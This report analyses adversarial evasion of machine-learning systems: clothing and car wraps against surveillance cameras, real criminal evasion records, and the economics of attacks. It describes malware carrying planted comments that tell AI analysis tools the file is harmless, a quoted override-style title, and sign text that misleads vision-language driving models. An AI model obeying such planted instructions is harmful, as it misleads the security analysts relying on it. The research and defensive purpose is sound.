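Road tests are slow, which helps explain why there are so few. Three drives past each sign took more than two hours per car. Many researchers still test their attacks only on models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, describes a sign attack that researchers printed on A4 paper, photographed and tested on academic models, much as Lu and colleagues had done eight years earlier.

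Newer driving software may have a different weakness. Some experimental systems use models that process both images and language, and The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which written commands on a sign misled such models. According to the article, this isn't yet a danger to existing cars. Spatial memory might offer little protection, because an attacker who adds a sign may need the car to read it only once.

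## Public demonstrations against surveillance cameras

Since August 2026, an artist and a security professional have drawn wide attention with printed patterns meant to hide people and cars from surveillance cameras. Most of their evidence comes from demonstrations, which can prove that a pattern worked at least once but don't give a success rate. The audience usually can't tell how many attempts came before the demonstration. By contrast, the researchers who put stickers on stop signs published their failures along with their successes.

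### A shirt for an unknown detector

The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt covered in blurred green and pink shapes in response to new police cameras outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy subway station in Berlin. Koebler (2026) reports in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* that they are the city's first police-run cameras that recognise objects. Weckert worries that such cameras can detect people lying on the ground and so lead police to homeless people.

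The police won't disclose which model the cameras run. Many similar cameras use a version of YOLO, so Weckert installed YOLO on his own camera as a substitute. He showed it a random pattern and noted the model's confidence score for detecting a person. Then he rotated parts of the pattern or changed the colours, and checked the score again. He calls this gradient ascent, but the steps he describes are closer to a query attack on his own copy of the model, which he could query without limit.

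Koebler tried the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. A green box labelled "PERSON" surrounded him, disappeared when he held up the shirt, and came back when he took it away. In footage described in Gizmodo's *Trend Alert*, the software missed the man at the front but put boxes around people far in the background, so the detector was working. But a shirt held up this way also covers part of the body, and it hangs flatter than it would if worn. Koebler doesn't mention a comparison with a plain shirt, so the pattern may not fully explain why the box disappeared.

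Weckert says he knows that the shirt works on YOLO but can't promise that it works on the police cameras, and he expects to design a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. The laboratory evidence supports his caution, since Bagley and colleagues' patches transferred unreliably to other detectors. Someone who wears the shirt at Kottbusser Tor also can't tell whether it is working, because any detection box around them appears only on a police screen.

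### Thirty-one million digital tests

Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, started a project called noRecognition. He spent a year building software that generates a pattern, tests it on a detector and adjusts it if the detector still finds the object, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He says he has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeat all 11 detectors he tried.

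One pattern may not defeat all 11 models. In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen calls beating a single model "a solved problem" but says he is still looking for one pattern that works across many. The models also do different jobs. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two models that recognise whose face it is. A hoodie that hides its wearer from a person detector may leave the face visible to another model.

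TechSpot describes all 11 as open source, but hamradio.my reports that one person detector came from the firmware of commercial cameras. In *The Camouflage Hoodie*, rawveg (2026) writes that Swearingen took apart the model file on cameras made by Flock Safety, a US company whose products read licence plates for the police. The file's name suggests a version of YOLOv5, a public base model. If this is the detector that hamradio.my describes, Swearingen had white-box access to a deployed lightweight detector, obtained in much the same way as the models that researchers copied from phone apps.

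In simulation, full-body clothing hid the wearer from the commercial cameras' detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%), compared with 90% against an ordinary small YOLOv5. A 61.7% success rate is much less useful to someone walking through a camera's view, who has to escape detection in one image after another.

As a good control, the project tests a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts its success rate. However, hamradio.my doesn't give the black garment's rate in the 240 tests, so it's unclear how much the pattern added. The site also warns that fabric folds and distance from the camera can weaken a pattern, and that a printed pattern doesn't hide body heat from a thermal camera. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, likewise calls the results promising but sees significant gaps between simulation and real-world use.

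Academic tests of adversarial clothing rarely varied the wearer's height and weight or the way the clothes were worn, according to a review covered in VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020). Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues tested more thoroughly in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2026). They tried seven disguises on 14 people who walked through a hall, a corridor and a control gate, then ran a larger study with 39 people of different ethnicities. They concluded that digital attacks work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

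### One Toyota and one camera

On 7 August 2026, Swearingen presented noRecognition at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. According to TechSpot, he told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective." The claim was that the software failed to classify the Yaris as a car, although it remained visible in the footage. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media hadn't yet released its video.

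The video supports the narrower claim that the camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the Yaris's windows as well as its body. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was more than 90% confident that it saw a vehicle when the car had no wrap. Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the wrap had to lower the score by more than 15 percentage points. The camera still detected the car when only the body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern appeared to have no effect. Carscoops says Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and heat.

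Covering the windows makes the result harder to interpret, because a car without visible windows looks less like a car whatever is printed on it. The team could have checked this by covering the same car and its windows in plain vinyl, but Carscoops doesn't mention such a test. The comparison could matter a lot, because Shrestha and colleagues' vehicle decals barely outperformed controls of the same size.

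It is also unclear how often the wrap works, because Carscoops does not report a count of successful passes. A wrap that works on only 5% of passes could still work on the first. To show with 95% confidence that it works at least 90% of the time, the team would need 29 successful passes in a row, and the result would apply only to similar speeds, distances and light.

A fair test would also measure how often the camera misses ordinary cars, because plate readers make many mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026), a report for NPR, cites a 2024 analysis in which a Californian police department found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of its alerts. Wanted cars are rare, so false alerts can outnumber correct ones even if the cameras read most plates correctly. Still, with errors this common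 among alerts, one missed car or misread plate is weak evidence that an adversarial pattern works.

Donut Media worked with Swearingen, so its video isn't an independent test. Neither Carscoops article quotes a response from Flock. I think the video shows that a heavily altered car can escape one real camera at least once, which is more than most laboratory papers show but still far from a usable method.

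Swearingen wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked", which requires evading many cameras. If a wrap worked 80% of the time, independently at each camera, a driver passing 20 cameras would have about a 1% chance of evading them all. Evading a few might still make a route harder to reconstruct. But Flock says its system can identify vehicles by details such as colour and decals, and few cars look like this Yaris, so a single detection would reveal more than usual.

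### Patterns on and around licence plates

A pattern that covers only the number plate is much less conspicuous. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that leaves a plate readable to people but disrupts the software that reads the characters. Carscoops suggests that a police officer directly behind the car probably wouldn't notice it. But the camera may still recognise the car by its make, model or roof rack, so the sticker doesn't make the driver anonymous.

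Max Harari's project, Scarecrow, puts a grey pattern on the frame around a license plate and leaves the plate itself untouched. According to The Blaze, Harari claims the pattern reduces a plate detector's confidence from 0.84 to 0.00. He generates a separate pattern for each plate from a photograph, and the owner needs a 3D printer to make the frame. He hasn't tested it on a real Flock camera, although he expects it to work on different cameras and models.

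The Blaze lists rotation, changes in brightness and motion blur as ways in which the method disrupts cameras. More likely, Harari's software simulated these conditions while optimising the pattern, as in the laboratory work on printed patches. If so, the pattern should be more robust to real conditions, but only a test with a printed frame on a moving car would show by how much.

The Blaze also reports the claim that drivers can use Scarecrow legally. That depends on the state, and it may not be true in Florida. Florida's statute on altered plates covers material on or around a plate that interferes with its "detectability" or with the ability to record it, so a plate that people can still read may be illegal. Since 1 October 2025, a knowing violation has been a misdemeanour punishable by up to 60 days in jail, rather than a traffic infraction. A frame that worked as Harari claims would appear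 to fit the statute's wording.

Some designers instead print imitation license plates on clothing, hoping that cameras will record them as real. Under Biggio and Roli's scheme, this is an attempt to make the system less useful to its operators rather than to evade it. It should be easier than evasion in one respect, because one success is enough to produce a false reading. But DeFlock The USA's *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026), from a site that opposes the cameras, warns that many systems also check for a vehicle's shape, speed and position on the road. It describes the shirts as clever commentary, not "a proven countermeasure".

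### Secret patterns and retrained cameras

According to Fast Company, Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking those patterns. He generates a separate pattern for each buyer, which protects buyers if an operator trains on a few known designs but makes the product harder to evaluate, because a test of one garment is weak evidence about another.

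The patterns probably won't stay secret once people wear the clothes. The camera still records the wearer, so its operator gets a picture of the pattern whenever someone walks past in it. The operator could also buy a shirt. hamradio.my describes the project as open source. If the published code includes the generator, the operator can produce thousands of training examples without waiting for customers to walk past.

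Laboratory results suggest that such training would help the operator but would not stop every attack. Training on patches of random colours made Wang, Lau and colleagues' car detector much harder to fool, even with patterns it had never seen, but a modified attack still pushed its average confidence below the usual threshold. Swearingen can also modify his patterns in response to a new detector, and he says his software now produces new ones every minute.

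His customers can't respond as quickly, because a printed hoodie stays the same while a software update can reach every camera in a network. This favours the defender, who can adapt after the buyer has committed to a pattern. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 to the project's crowdfunding campaign, according to rawveg, or an average of about $171 each. A buyer whose pattern stops working would have to pay again, and probably wouldn't know it had stopped.

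In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without protecting them. He sees no reason to trust it without serious testing, or to assume that a tested design will work against the next version of the software. He was writing about face recognition, the day before Swearingen's presentation, but his point applies to person detection too. Manufacturers' claims also need testing, such as NtechLab's. *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, published by Biometric Update, reports that the company says its face recognition software works despite such designs.

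### Signs on poles and sawn-off cameras

Most of the direct action against Flock's cameras that Anderson describes involves no machine learning. A few times a week, Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, uses a roof rake to hold a sign in front of a camera near his house. He got the idea from a man in Florida who used a pool skimmer. NPR's review of local news found that people had vandalised Flock cameras in at least 36 states. They have stolen or shot at cameras, sawn through their poles and painted over their lenses.

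A sign blocks the camera's view whatever model the camera runs, and a software update doesn't restore it. O'Rourke can see that the sign is in the right place, and it protects every passing driver, whereas a wrap protects only one car. But he has to stand there holding it. Breaking a camera disables it until somebody replaces it, but carries a much higher legal risk. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says that people who vandalise the cameras are committing a felony and should take their concerns to their city council.

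At least 100 cities have switched off surveillance cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to the campaign group DeFlock, cited by Anderson. For someone who wants fewer cars tracked, a cancelled contract achieves far more than any adversarial pattern. But it doesn't help someone who has to pass a camera tomorrow, who is the likely buyer of a patterned shirt or sticker.

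### Privacy and evasion

Weckert and Swearingen both say they are defending privacy. Swearingen felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track him, and Weckert wants to teach people about surveillance and show them that they can push back. A shirt can serve Weckert's aims even if it doesn't fool a detection system. Skinner-Thompson (2017), a legal scholar, argues that a person who hides their identity in public, for example with a hoodie, may be expressing opposition to surveillance. A loud pattern helps a wearer express that opposition because other people notice it.

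Police and camera companies have reason to see the same products as tools for evasion. Police leaders told Anderson that Flock's cameras help them find stolen vehicles and missing people, and a pattern that hides a protester's car would also hide a stolen one. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, also describe adversarial patches as a way to preserve privacy, but consider them too conspicuous for practical use. Their alternative is a shirt that looks plain black until a built-in heater brings out the pattern. A burglar could keep the pattern hidden in the street and turn on the heater before entering a shop.

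The threat model is therefore almost the same for a protester and a burglar. Both want the detector to miss a person, both can change only what they wear, and neither sees the detector's output. If they buy the pattern from someone like Swearingen, neither needs any knowledge of machine learning. The main difference is the consequence of failure. A protester whose shirt doesn't work is usually no worse off than in ordinary clothes and has still protested, but a burglar has set off the alarm while wearing something that witnesses will remember.

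## Records of what real attackers have done

Unlike people who design patterns against surveillance cameras, who want an audience, criminals who evade a detector usually want to go unnoticed. Outsiders know about them mostly from security companies' logs, court cases and incident databases. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) use such records to argue that actual attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics rather than with the mathematics of adversarial examples.

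The idea for the paper came from a research seminar in July 2022, where attendees from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". Two of the six authors worked for Norton, one for Meta and one for the security company Robust Intelligence, so the team could draw on working products whose internals outsiders rarely see.

A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or in which anyone had computed a gradient.

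### Nine thousand uncertain pages

The team then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) reports that fixed lists of known phishing pages can't keep up with new ones, so some companies use models that check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's. The security company's detector appears in *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The detector consists of several image classifiers, each looking for a different sign of phishing, such as a familiar logo or a login form. The product blocks or allows a page based on their combined score.

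In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages scored so close to the threshold that human experts had to check them. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A detector can have trouble classifying such pages even when the attacker makes no effort to evade it, just as the sandbox filter described earlier had trouble with unfamiliar software tools.

The researchers then looked at a small subset of the remaining pages. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 "evasive" ones. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of MITRE's case record, lists how often each trick appeared. The most common were a company name in a different style (25), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Other pages stretched the logo, added a background pattern or left the logo out. The counts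 add up to 147, so many pages must have combined two or more tricks. None of these tricks requires any knowledge of the model beyond a guess that it compares logos.

By this report's definition, these pages are adversarial examples if their makers altered them on purpose. Some makers may not have, since poor copying can also blur a logo. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, cites analyses of real phishing pages as evidence that detectors are prone to adversarial evasion. This is compatible with the title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, which concerns how attackers make such pages, not whether the pages exist.

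The pages had little success against the whole system. MITRE reports that the altered logos fooled the model that compares brands but that other components flagged the sites. Apruzzese and colleagues instead report that the detector was unsure and experts had to decide. If their account is right, the pages at least took up some of the company's analysts' time.

### What 100 pages can rule out

The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the experts would never have seen a page that it confidently classified as harmless. A capable attacker would aim for that confident misclassification, as Biggio and colleagues advised. The sample would include pages from a less skilled attacker who computed a gradient but stopped as soon as the score crossed the threshold.

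Even for doubtful pages, finding no computed changes in 100 doesn't mean that there were none. If a share p of the pages had computed changes, a random sample of 100 would contain none with a probability of

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the sample rules out a share above 3% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the pages the researchers sampled from, which excluded those unlike the training data. If 1,000 pages were left, for example, up to 30 could have had computed changes that month. The bound also assumes a random sample, so it doesn't hold if the researchers picked pages because they showed visible tricks.

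Analysts also had to recognise computed changes. Small changes to an image are designed to be hard to see, and a computed pattern behind a logo might pass for decoration. The finished page also doesn't show how its maker produced it, so an analyst would have trouble telling a file altered with a gradient from one altered by the random trial and error that Nasr and colleagues considered.

Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their paper's title suggests. They end their conference presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Others have since repeated the point by citing their work. In May 2026, for example, elShehaby and Matrawy wrote that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but they cited Apruzzese's work and hadn't made a new search. The phishing data was almost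 four years old by then.

### Facebook's layers

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook detects spam. The first layers block high-volume attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning (large neural networks) is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused it.

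Suppose an attack needs 1,000 queries and the first layer blocks an account after 20 suspicious posts. The spammer would need 50 accounts, and most of the answers would come from the first layer, so a gradient estimated from them would be useless against the neural network at the end.

The last stages still matter. In *Deep Entity Classification*, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) estimate that a neural network that continuously classifies Facebook's accounts reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what older methods had achieved. A spammer who could reliably fool the network would therefore gain something, but only after getting past the other defences.

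A description of a defence can explain why a spammer would find gradients unattractive, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tried them. Limits on each account also don't stop an attacker who has enough accounts. MITRE includes a case from February 2026 in which Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of its Claude models, allegedly by sending 16 million queries from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Their aim was to train their own models, not to evade a detector, and few detectors are worth that much effort. But the case shows that some organisations will send far more queries than most attacks in the literature need if the reward is large enough.

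### Why successful evasion leaves few records

The AI Incident Database builds its entries from published reports. One entry, which includes *Report 4754*, draws on 13 reports about a scam that targeted Gmail users with fake automated phone calls. Victims of such a scam hear the call and can describe it to a journalist, but someone who opens a malicious attachment that Gmail has misrouted sees only an attachment. If investigators later find the malware, they will probably record an infection and may never ask why the scanner missed it.

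An evasion therefore enters the database only if somebody discovers it, traces it to an error by a model, and publishes the finding. If each step happened one time in ten, only one evasion in 1,000 would get an entry, and there would be an 82% chance that none of 200 successful attacks appeared. The real odds are unknown but plausibly low at each step, and companies have little reason to publicize that somebody fooled their product. Preparation is also hard to notice because, as MITRE points out, an attacker can test an adversarial example on an offline copy of the model or with very few queries.

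In September 2024, MITRE opened a website where organisations can report AI incidents directly (MITRE, 2024). The record therefore depends less on press coverage, but victims still have to notice an attack and be willing to report it.

The lack of cases is still some evidence that few attackers use adversarial examples. Security companies watch criminal markets, and criminals who find a profitable method tend to sell it, as they do with kits for malicious Office documents. If many groups were using a tool that computed adversarial examples, somebody would probably have found it by now. A state that uses one privately against a few targets could go unnoticed for much longer.

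### Criminals and researchers in ATLAS

ATLAS is a better place to look than a general incident database because it specialises in attacks on AI. But many of its cases are tests by researchers. MITRE labels each case as an incident or an exercise, and in the July 2026 version only 18 of the cases numbered 1 to 67 are incidents. Even an incident isn't always a crime, since one of the 18 is a security lapse that researchers discovered at the face recognition company Clearview AI.

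Most of the incidents involve stolen passwords, poisoned training data, malicious software packages or other methods unrelated to evasion. The table shows four that do involve getting past a model, followed by three exercises against commercial products.

| Target | Who attacked it | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face check at a Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Two criminals | Animated photos of other people, sent through a fake camera | $77 million from fraudulent invoices |
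| ID.me identity check for benefits in California, 2020–2021 | One criminal | Fake driving licences and selfies in matching wigs | At least $3.4 million |
| Phishing detector, 2022 | Unknown criminals | Logos altered by hand | One model fooled, pages flagged by other components |
| Identity checks at financial services, 2024 | Criminal sellers of a tool called ProKYC | Fake documents and artificial selfie videos | Tool on sale to other criminals |
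| Cylance antivirus, 2019 | Researchers at Skylight Cyber | Content from harmless files added to malware | Malware not detected |
| Proofpoint email filter, 2019 | Researchers at Silent Break Security | Substitute model trained on leaked scores | Malicious emails with favourable scores |
| Kaspersky antimalware model, 2021 | Kaspersky's own researchers | Gradient of a substitute model | Most altered files not detected |

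The criminals made money without using gradients, and the only gradient-based attack in the table came from a vendor's own staff. In the Shanghai case, the two men installed software on modified phones that replaced the camera's picture with a video of their choice. This let them set every pixel, a level of control that researchers assume in laboratory attacks but that a burglar in front of a camera lacks. They used it to show the system a convincing image of someone else's face. They did not need an adversarial example, though one might also have worked.

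MITRE also rates each technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, or "realized" if a real attacker has used it (*Updates*, 2025). In the 2026 catalogue, altering an input by hand is "realized", but computing the changes is only "demonstrated", whether the attacker works from the model itself, its outputs or a substitute model. The ratings depend on the cases MITRE knows about, so they share the weaknesses of the incident record.

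### How the researchers beat Cylance and Proofpoint

The two bypasses in 2019 were the work of security researchers, so they are not evidence that criminals were already attacking machine-learning detectors in this way. They do show what an outsider with a copy of a product could learn.

The Skylight researchers read Cylance's patents and public talks, then turned on detailed logging in the product. The logs showed how it scored files, and that a second model could override the first if it classified a file as good. The researchers took content from files the product trusted and added it to malware. The same content worked on different malicious files, so an attacker who had it wouldn't have needed to repeat the analysis. The decisive weakness was in how the product combined its two models, and Evtimov and colleagues also found problems of this kind in the systems they examined.

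Proofpoint's commercial email filter left its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. The Silent Break researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of the model. From this copy they learned which words would improve a message's score. This technique, called model stealing, was practical because the filter revealed its scores.

Proofpoint replied in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the researchers had attacked one spam engine, which customers commonly use with another scoring service. MITRE writes that the researchers bypassed the live system. Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the result, but its objection is fair because a good score from one engine doesn't guarantee delivery. The researchers also published their code, so criminals could have copied the method without leaving any sign of where they got it.

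The Kaspersky test comes closest to the laboratory attacks. The product calculated a file's features on the customer's computer and sent them to a model on Kaspersky's servers. The researchers worked out the features from the software on the computer, used the product's verdicts to label a collection of files, and trained a substitute model on those files. They then used the substitute's gradient to alter malware. An outsider could have followed the same steps, although the researchers worked for Kaspersky and may have found the reverse engineering easier.

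Attackers can also get a copy of a model by ordinary hacking. In another exercise, Microsoft's security testers entered the company's network with a valid account, found the model behind an internal service, and copied it and its training data. They prepared adversarial examples offline, then used them successfully on the live service. A criminal with that access might prefer to steal something more valuable than a model.

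### Altered images in illicit advertising

The best evidence of criminals fooling image classifiers on a large scale comes from advertising for pornography and prostitution. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from social media and found more than 4,000 that advertisers had altered to get past detectors of explicit content. The advertisers added noise and other visible distortions but left enough of the picture clear to attract customers.

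These are adversarial examples that real attackers made for money, and they weren't isolated cases. They look nothing like the barely visible changes in most research on images. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the advertiser only has to preserve the content. The count is a minimum because the researchers could find only the altered images that their own search tool recognised.

Tests by other researchers suggest that advertisers don't use gradients because they don't need them. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports that random noise was enough to fool the pornography detectors of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on some images. In another test, which changed selected pixels, 54% of the altered images got past Microsoft's detector, and 50 queries could be enough to produce such an image. An advertiser with a few spare accounts can make 50 attempts. These detectors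 have probably changed since 2019, so the rates are weak evidence about the current ones.

### Instructions planted for a language model

Since 2025, some malware has contained text meant for AI tools. Security companies increasingly extract the readable text from a suspicious file and ask a language model what the file does. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes attempts to interfere with this step. Fetterman works with Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which collected 84 samples of this malware from four families between January 2025 and July 2026.

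The earliest is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Whoever wrote it put a comment at the top telling AI tools that the script only performs harmless arithmetic and that they needn't analyse it. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Talos found it word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Copying a comment is easy, which helps explain why this one spread even though nobody could be sure that it worked.

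In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Three separate analyses would all go wrong about 4% of the time if runs were independent, and more often in practice, because a comment that fools a model once is more likely to fool it again. An earlier case in ATLAS was less successful. In June 2025, Check Point Research reported unfinished malware called Skynet, which contained an instruction for AI tools to declare it harmless, but the instruction had no effect on the models the researchers tested.

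Talos searches specifically for such text, so its 84 samples can't be used to estimate what share of malware contains it. But they show that several attackers expect AI to analyze their malware and have started trying to counter it. The incident databases contain weaker evidence than this for computed adversarial examples.

A planted instruction fits the broad definition of an adversarial example but not the narrow one, which covers only changes chosen for their numerical effect on a score. An instruction works through its meaning instead. The language model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, and it may mistake a sentence in the file for part of the request. The attacker can write that sentence without a substitute model or any queries.

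Most lightweight detectors are immune to this because they can't follow instructions. A model like Magika processes the comment only as bytes. The risk comes later, when a language model examines the files that the small models have passed on.

Malware that gets through does the same harm either way, but the defender needs a different remedy. Retraining a file classifier on altered bytes won't stop a language model from following an instruction written in the file. Fetterman recommends building the analysis so that the model always treats text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. He also argues that defenders can always detect the technique, because the instruction has to be in plain text. Harmless programs rarely have a reason to contain text telling AI tools to leave them alone, so such text is a warning sign.

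That advantage may not last, because a search for known phrases misses new wording, and an attacker doesn't have to use a readable sentence. MITRE notes that in some attacks on chatbots, attackers compute a string of text that looks like nonsense to a person but changes what the model does. Nasr and colleagues adapted such a method for their attack on Magika. Malware with such a string would contain an adversarial example in the narrow sense, and an analyst looking for suspicious sentences could easily overlook it.

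## What an attack costs, from contests and measurements

Most of the criminals in these records used simple methods, and the usual explanation is cost. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attacker can succeed with enough resources, so a defence works by raising the price. An attacker who thinks like a business compares the routes by their expected gain:

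expected gain = p × V − C

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of the attempt. As an invented example, suppose a simple trick works half the time and costs 50, while an optimised attack works 90% of the time and costs 600.

| Prize | Gain from the trick | Gain from the optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 300 |
| 5,000 | 2,450 | 3,900 |

The optimised attack costs 550 more and adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success, so it pays only if the prize is above 1,375.

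This assumes a single attempt. An attacker who can keep trying until something works, as spammers usually can, pays an average of 100 per success with the trick (50 ÷ 0.5) and 667 with the optimised attack (600 ÷ 0.9), if the attempts are independent. The trick is then better whatever the prize. A penalty for failure, which burglars usually face, favours the optimised attack. If each failure costs a further 2,000 and the prize is 1,000, a single attempt loses 550 on average with the trick but gains 100 with the optimised attack.

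Reuse also favours the optimised attack. If the work that costs 600 serves ten attacks, each costs 60 and gains 840 at a prize of 1,000. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, doubts that reuse is so easy. In a public exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, he says the expensive part is building a tool whose output varies enough to leave no recognisable mark, not computing an adversarial example. He bets that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if attackers used them at scale. That is a vendor's bet, not a measurement. But in the Gmail test, Nasr and colleagues found that trying more candidate changes at each step soon brought diminishing returns, which also suggests that computing power isn't the main constraint.

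At a prize of 1,000, the attacker already prefers the trick to the optimised attack, so a defence that stops only the optimised attack gains the operator nothing. Raff and colleagues point out that robust models are expensive and less accurate, and that other design choices may deal with the risk. The company that would pay for a defence may also not be the one harmed by an attack. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, if malware gets past a detector and the victim pays a ransom, the contract usually protects the detector's vendor.

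### What research papers count

Real figures for p, V and C are scarce. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in money, and those three counted expenses but not human effort. About a quarter of the 88 didn't mention economics.

Papers on attacks usually measure effort by counting queries, because software can easily log them. But a low count may only mean that the attacker spent a long time thinking between queries.

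### A phishing contest scored by queries

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which teams received ten artificial phishing pages and had to get each past seven models by changing the page's code without changing its appearance. Each model returned a probability that the page was phishing, and the page passed if this fell below 0.1. Each success earned one point, and the team with fewer queries won a tie.

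Four of the nine entrants scored the full 70 points. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the dates of their submissions from the organisers:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The two-person winning team used about half as many queries as the third-placed entrant, who worked alone, but finished 30 days later. Counted in calendar days, the winners took 84 person-days and the third-placed entrant took 12.

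However, the winners may have spent most of those days on other things. Kaspersky, whose employees won, writes that when they entered, the leader already had a full score with 343 queries. The leader reached that score on day 41. Apruzzese and colleagues find such a late start hard to believe, because Kaspersky's team had made a submission ten days earlier and submitted nine pages that fooled every model only seven hours after the leader's final submission.

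A better estimate of the labour comes from the organisers' own testers. They needed a few days of intense effort and about 5,000 queries, and they already knew something about the system's internals. If a skilled person costs 500 a day (another invented figure), three days cost 1,500. The queries would have to cost 0.30 each to match that.

The winners and the third-placed entrant relied mainly on expertise. The winners considered using the models' answers to build copies of them, but the scoring made that impractical. Instead, they drew on their knowledge of how phishers disguise pages, and mixed the encoded page with a passage from the Bible to make the text look more ordinary to the models. Ryan Reeves, who came third, found a well-known company's home page that all seven models accepted and hid his phishing pages inside its code. The fourth team probably automated its search, which used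 far more queries but perhaps little human time. Automation didn't guarantee success, since the entrant in last place made 110,222 queries and scored three points.

The scoring influenced these choices. After day 12, everyone could see that the score to beat was 608 queries, so later teams had a reason to spend time reducing their query counts. A criminal would save either time or queries, depending on which cost more.

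The contest was also easier than attacking a product in some ways. Contestants could see the models' scores, and they didn't risk losing an account for submitting a phishing page. Kaspersky adds that real products don't rely on a page's code alone. But a real phisher has more freedom to change a page's appearance, as long as the victim still believes it.

### Working malware costs more

The contest also had a malware track, in which entrants altered 50 malicious programs to get them past six models. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the winners achieved 196 of the 300 possible evasions with 600 queries, about three per evasion. They had also entered the defenders' track, and knowing their own defences gave them a slight edge.

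Kaspersky's team first tried the method that most research would suggest, training a substitute model on a public dataset and using its gradient to alter the malware. The altered files often evaded other models the team had trained, even ones with different architectures, but five of the six contest models still detected them. The team then worked out which features mattered most and changed those by hand. This would have earned about 180 points, enough for second place, if all the files had still worked, but some behaved differently in the organisers' sandbox and the team came sixth. An attacker also has to check that each altered program still runs, and a count of queries does not include that work.

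Of nearly 90,000 submissions designed to evade the best defending models, fewer than 0.2% succeeded. This is little evidence of how hard a usable detector is to evade, because the model that won the defenders' track also flagged most of the ordinary, harmless programs that Kaspersky's team gave it. No mail service could use a detector like that. The organisers had required a false positive rate below 1% on a hidden set of files, but those files may not have been representative.

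The winning attackers in the 2020 contest used a low-effort method to get all 50 of their files past every detector, including the winning defence, which stopped 77% of the malware that entrants submitted. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, they embedded each malicious program in another program.

### When a blocked query costs more

All queries cost the same in these contests. On a social media site, an upload that the filter accepts costs almost nothing, but one that it blocks can get the account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count the two separately:

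cost = Q × c + F × f

Q is the total number of queries, and c is the basic cost of each. F is the number of those queries that the detector flags as bad, and f is the additional cost of each flagged query.

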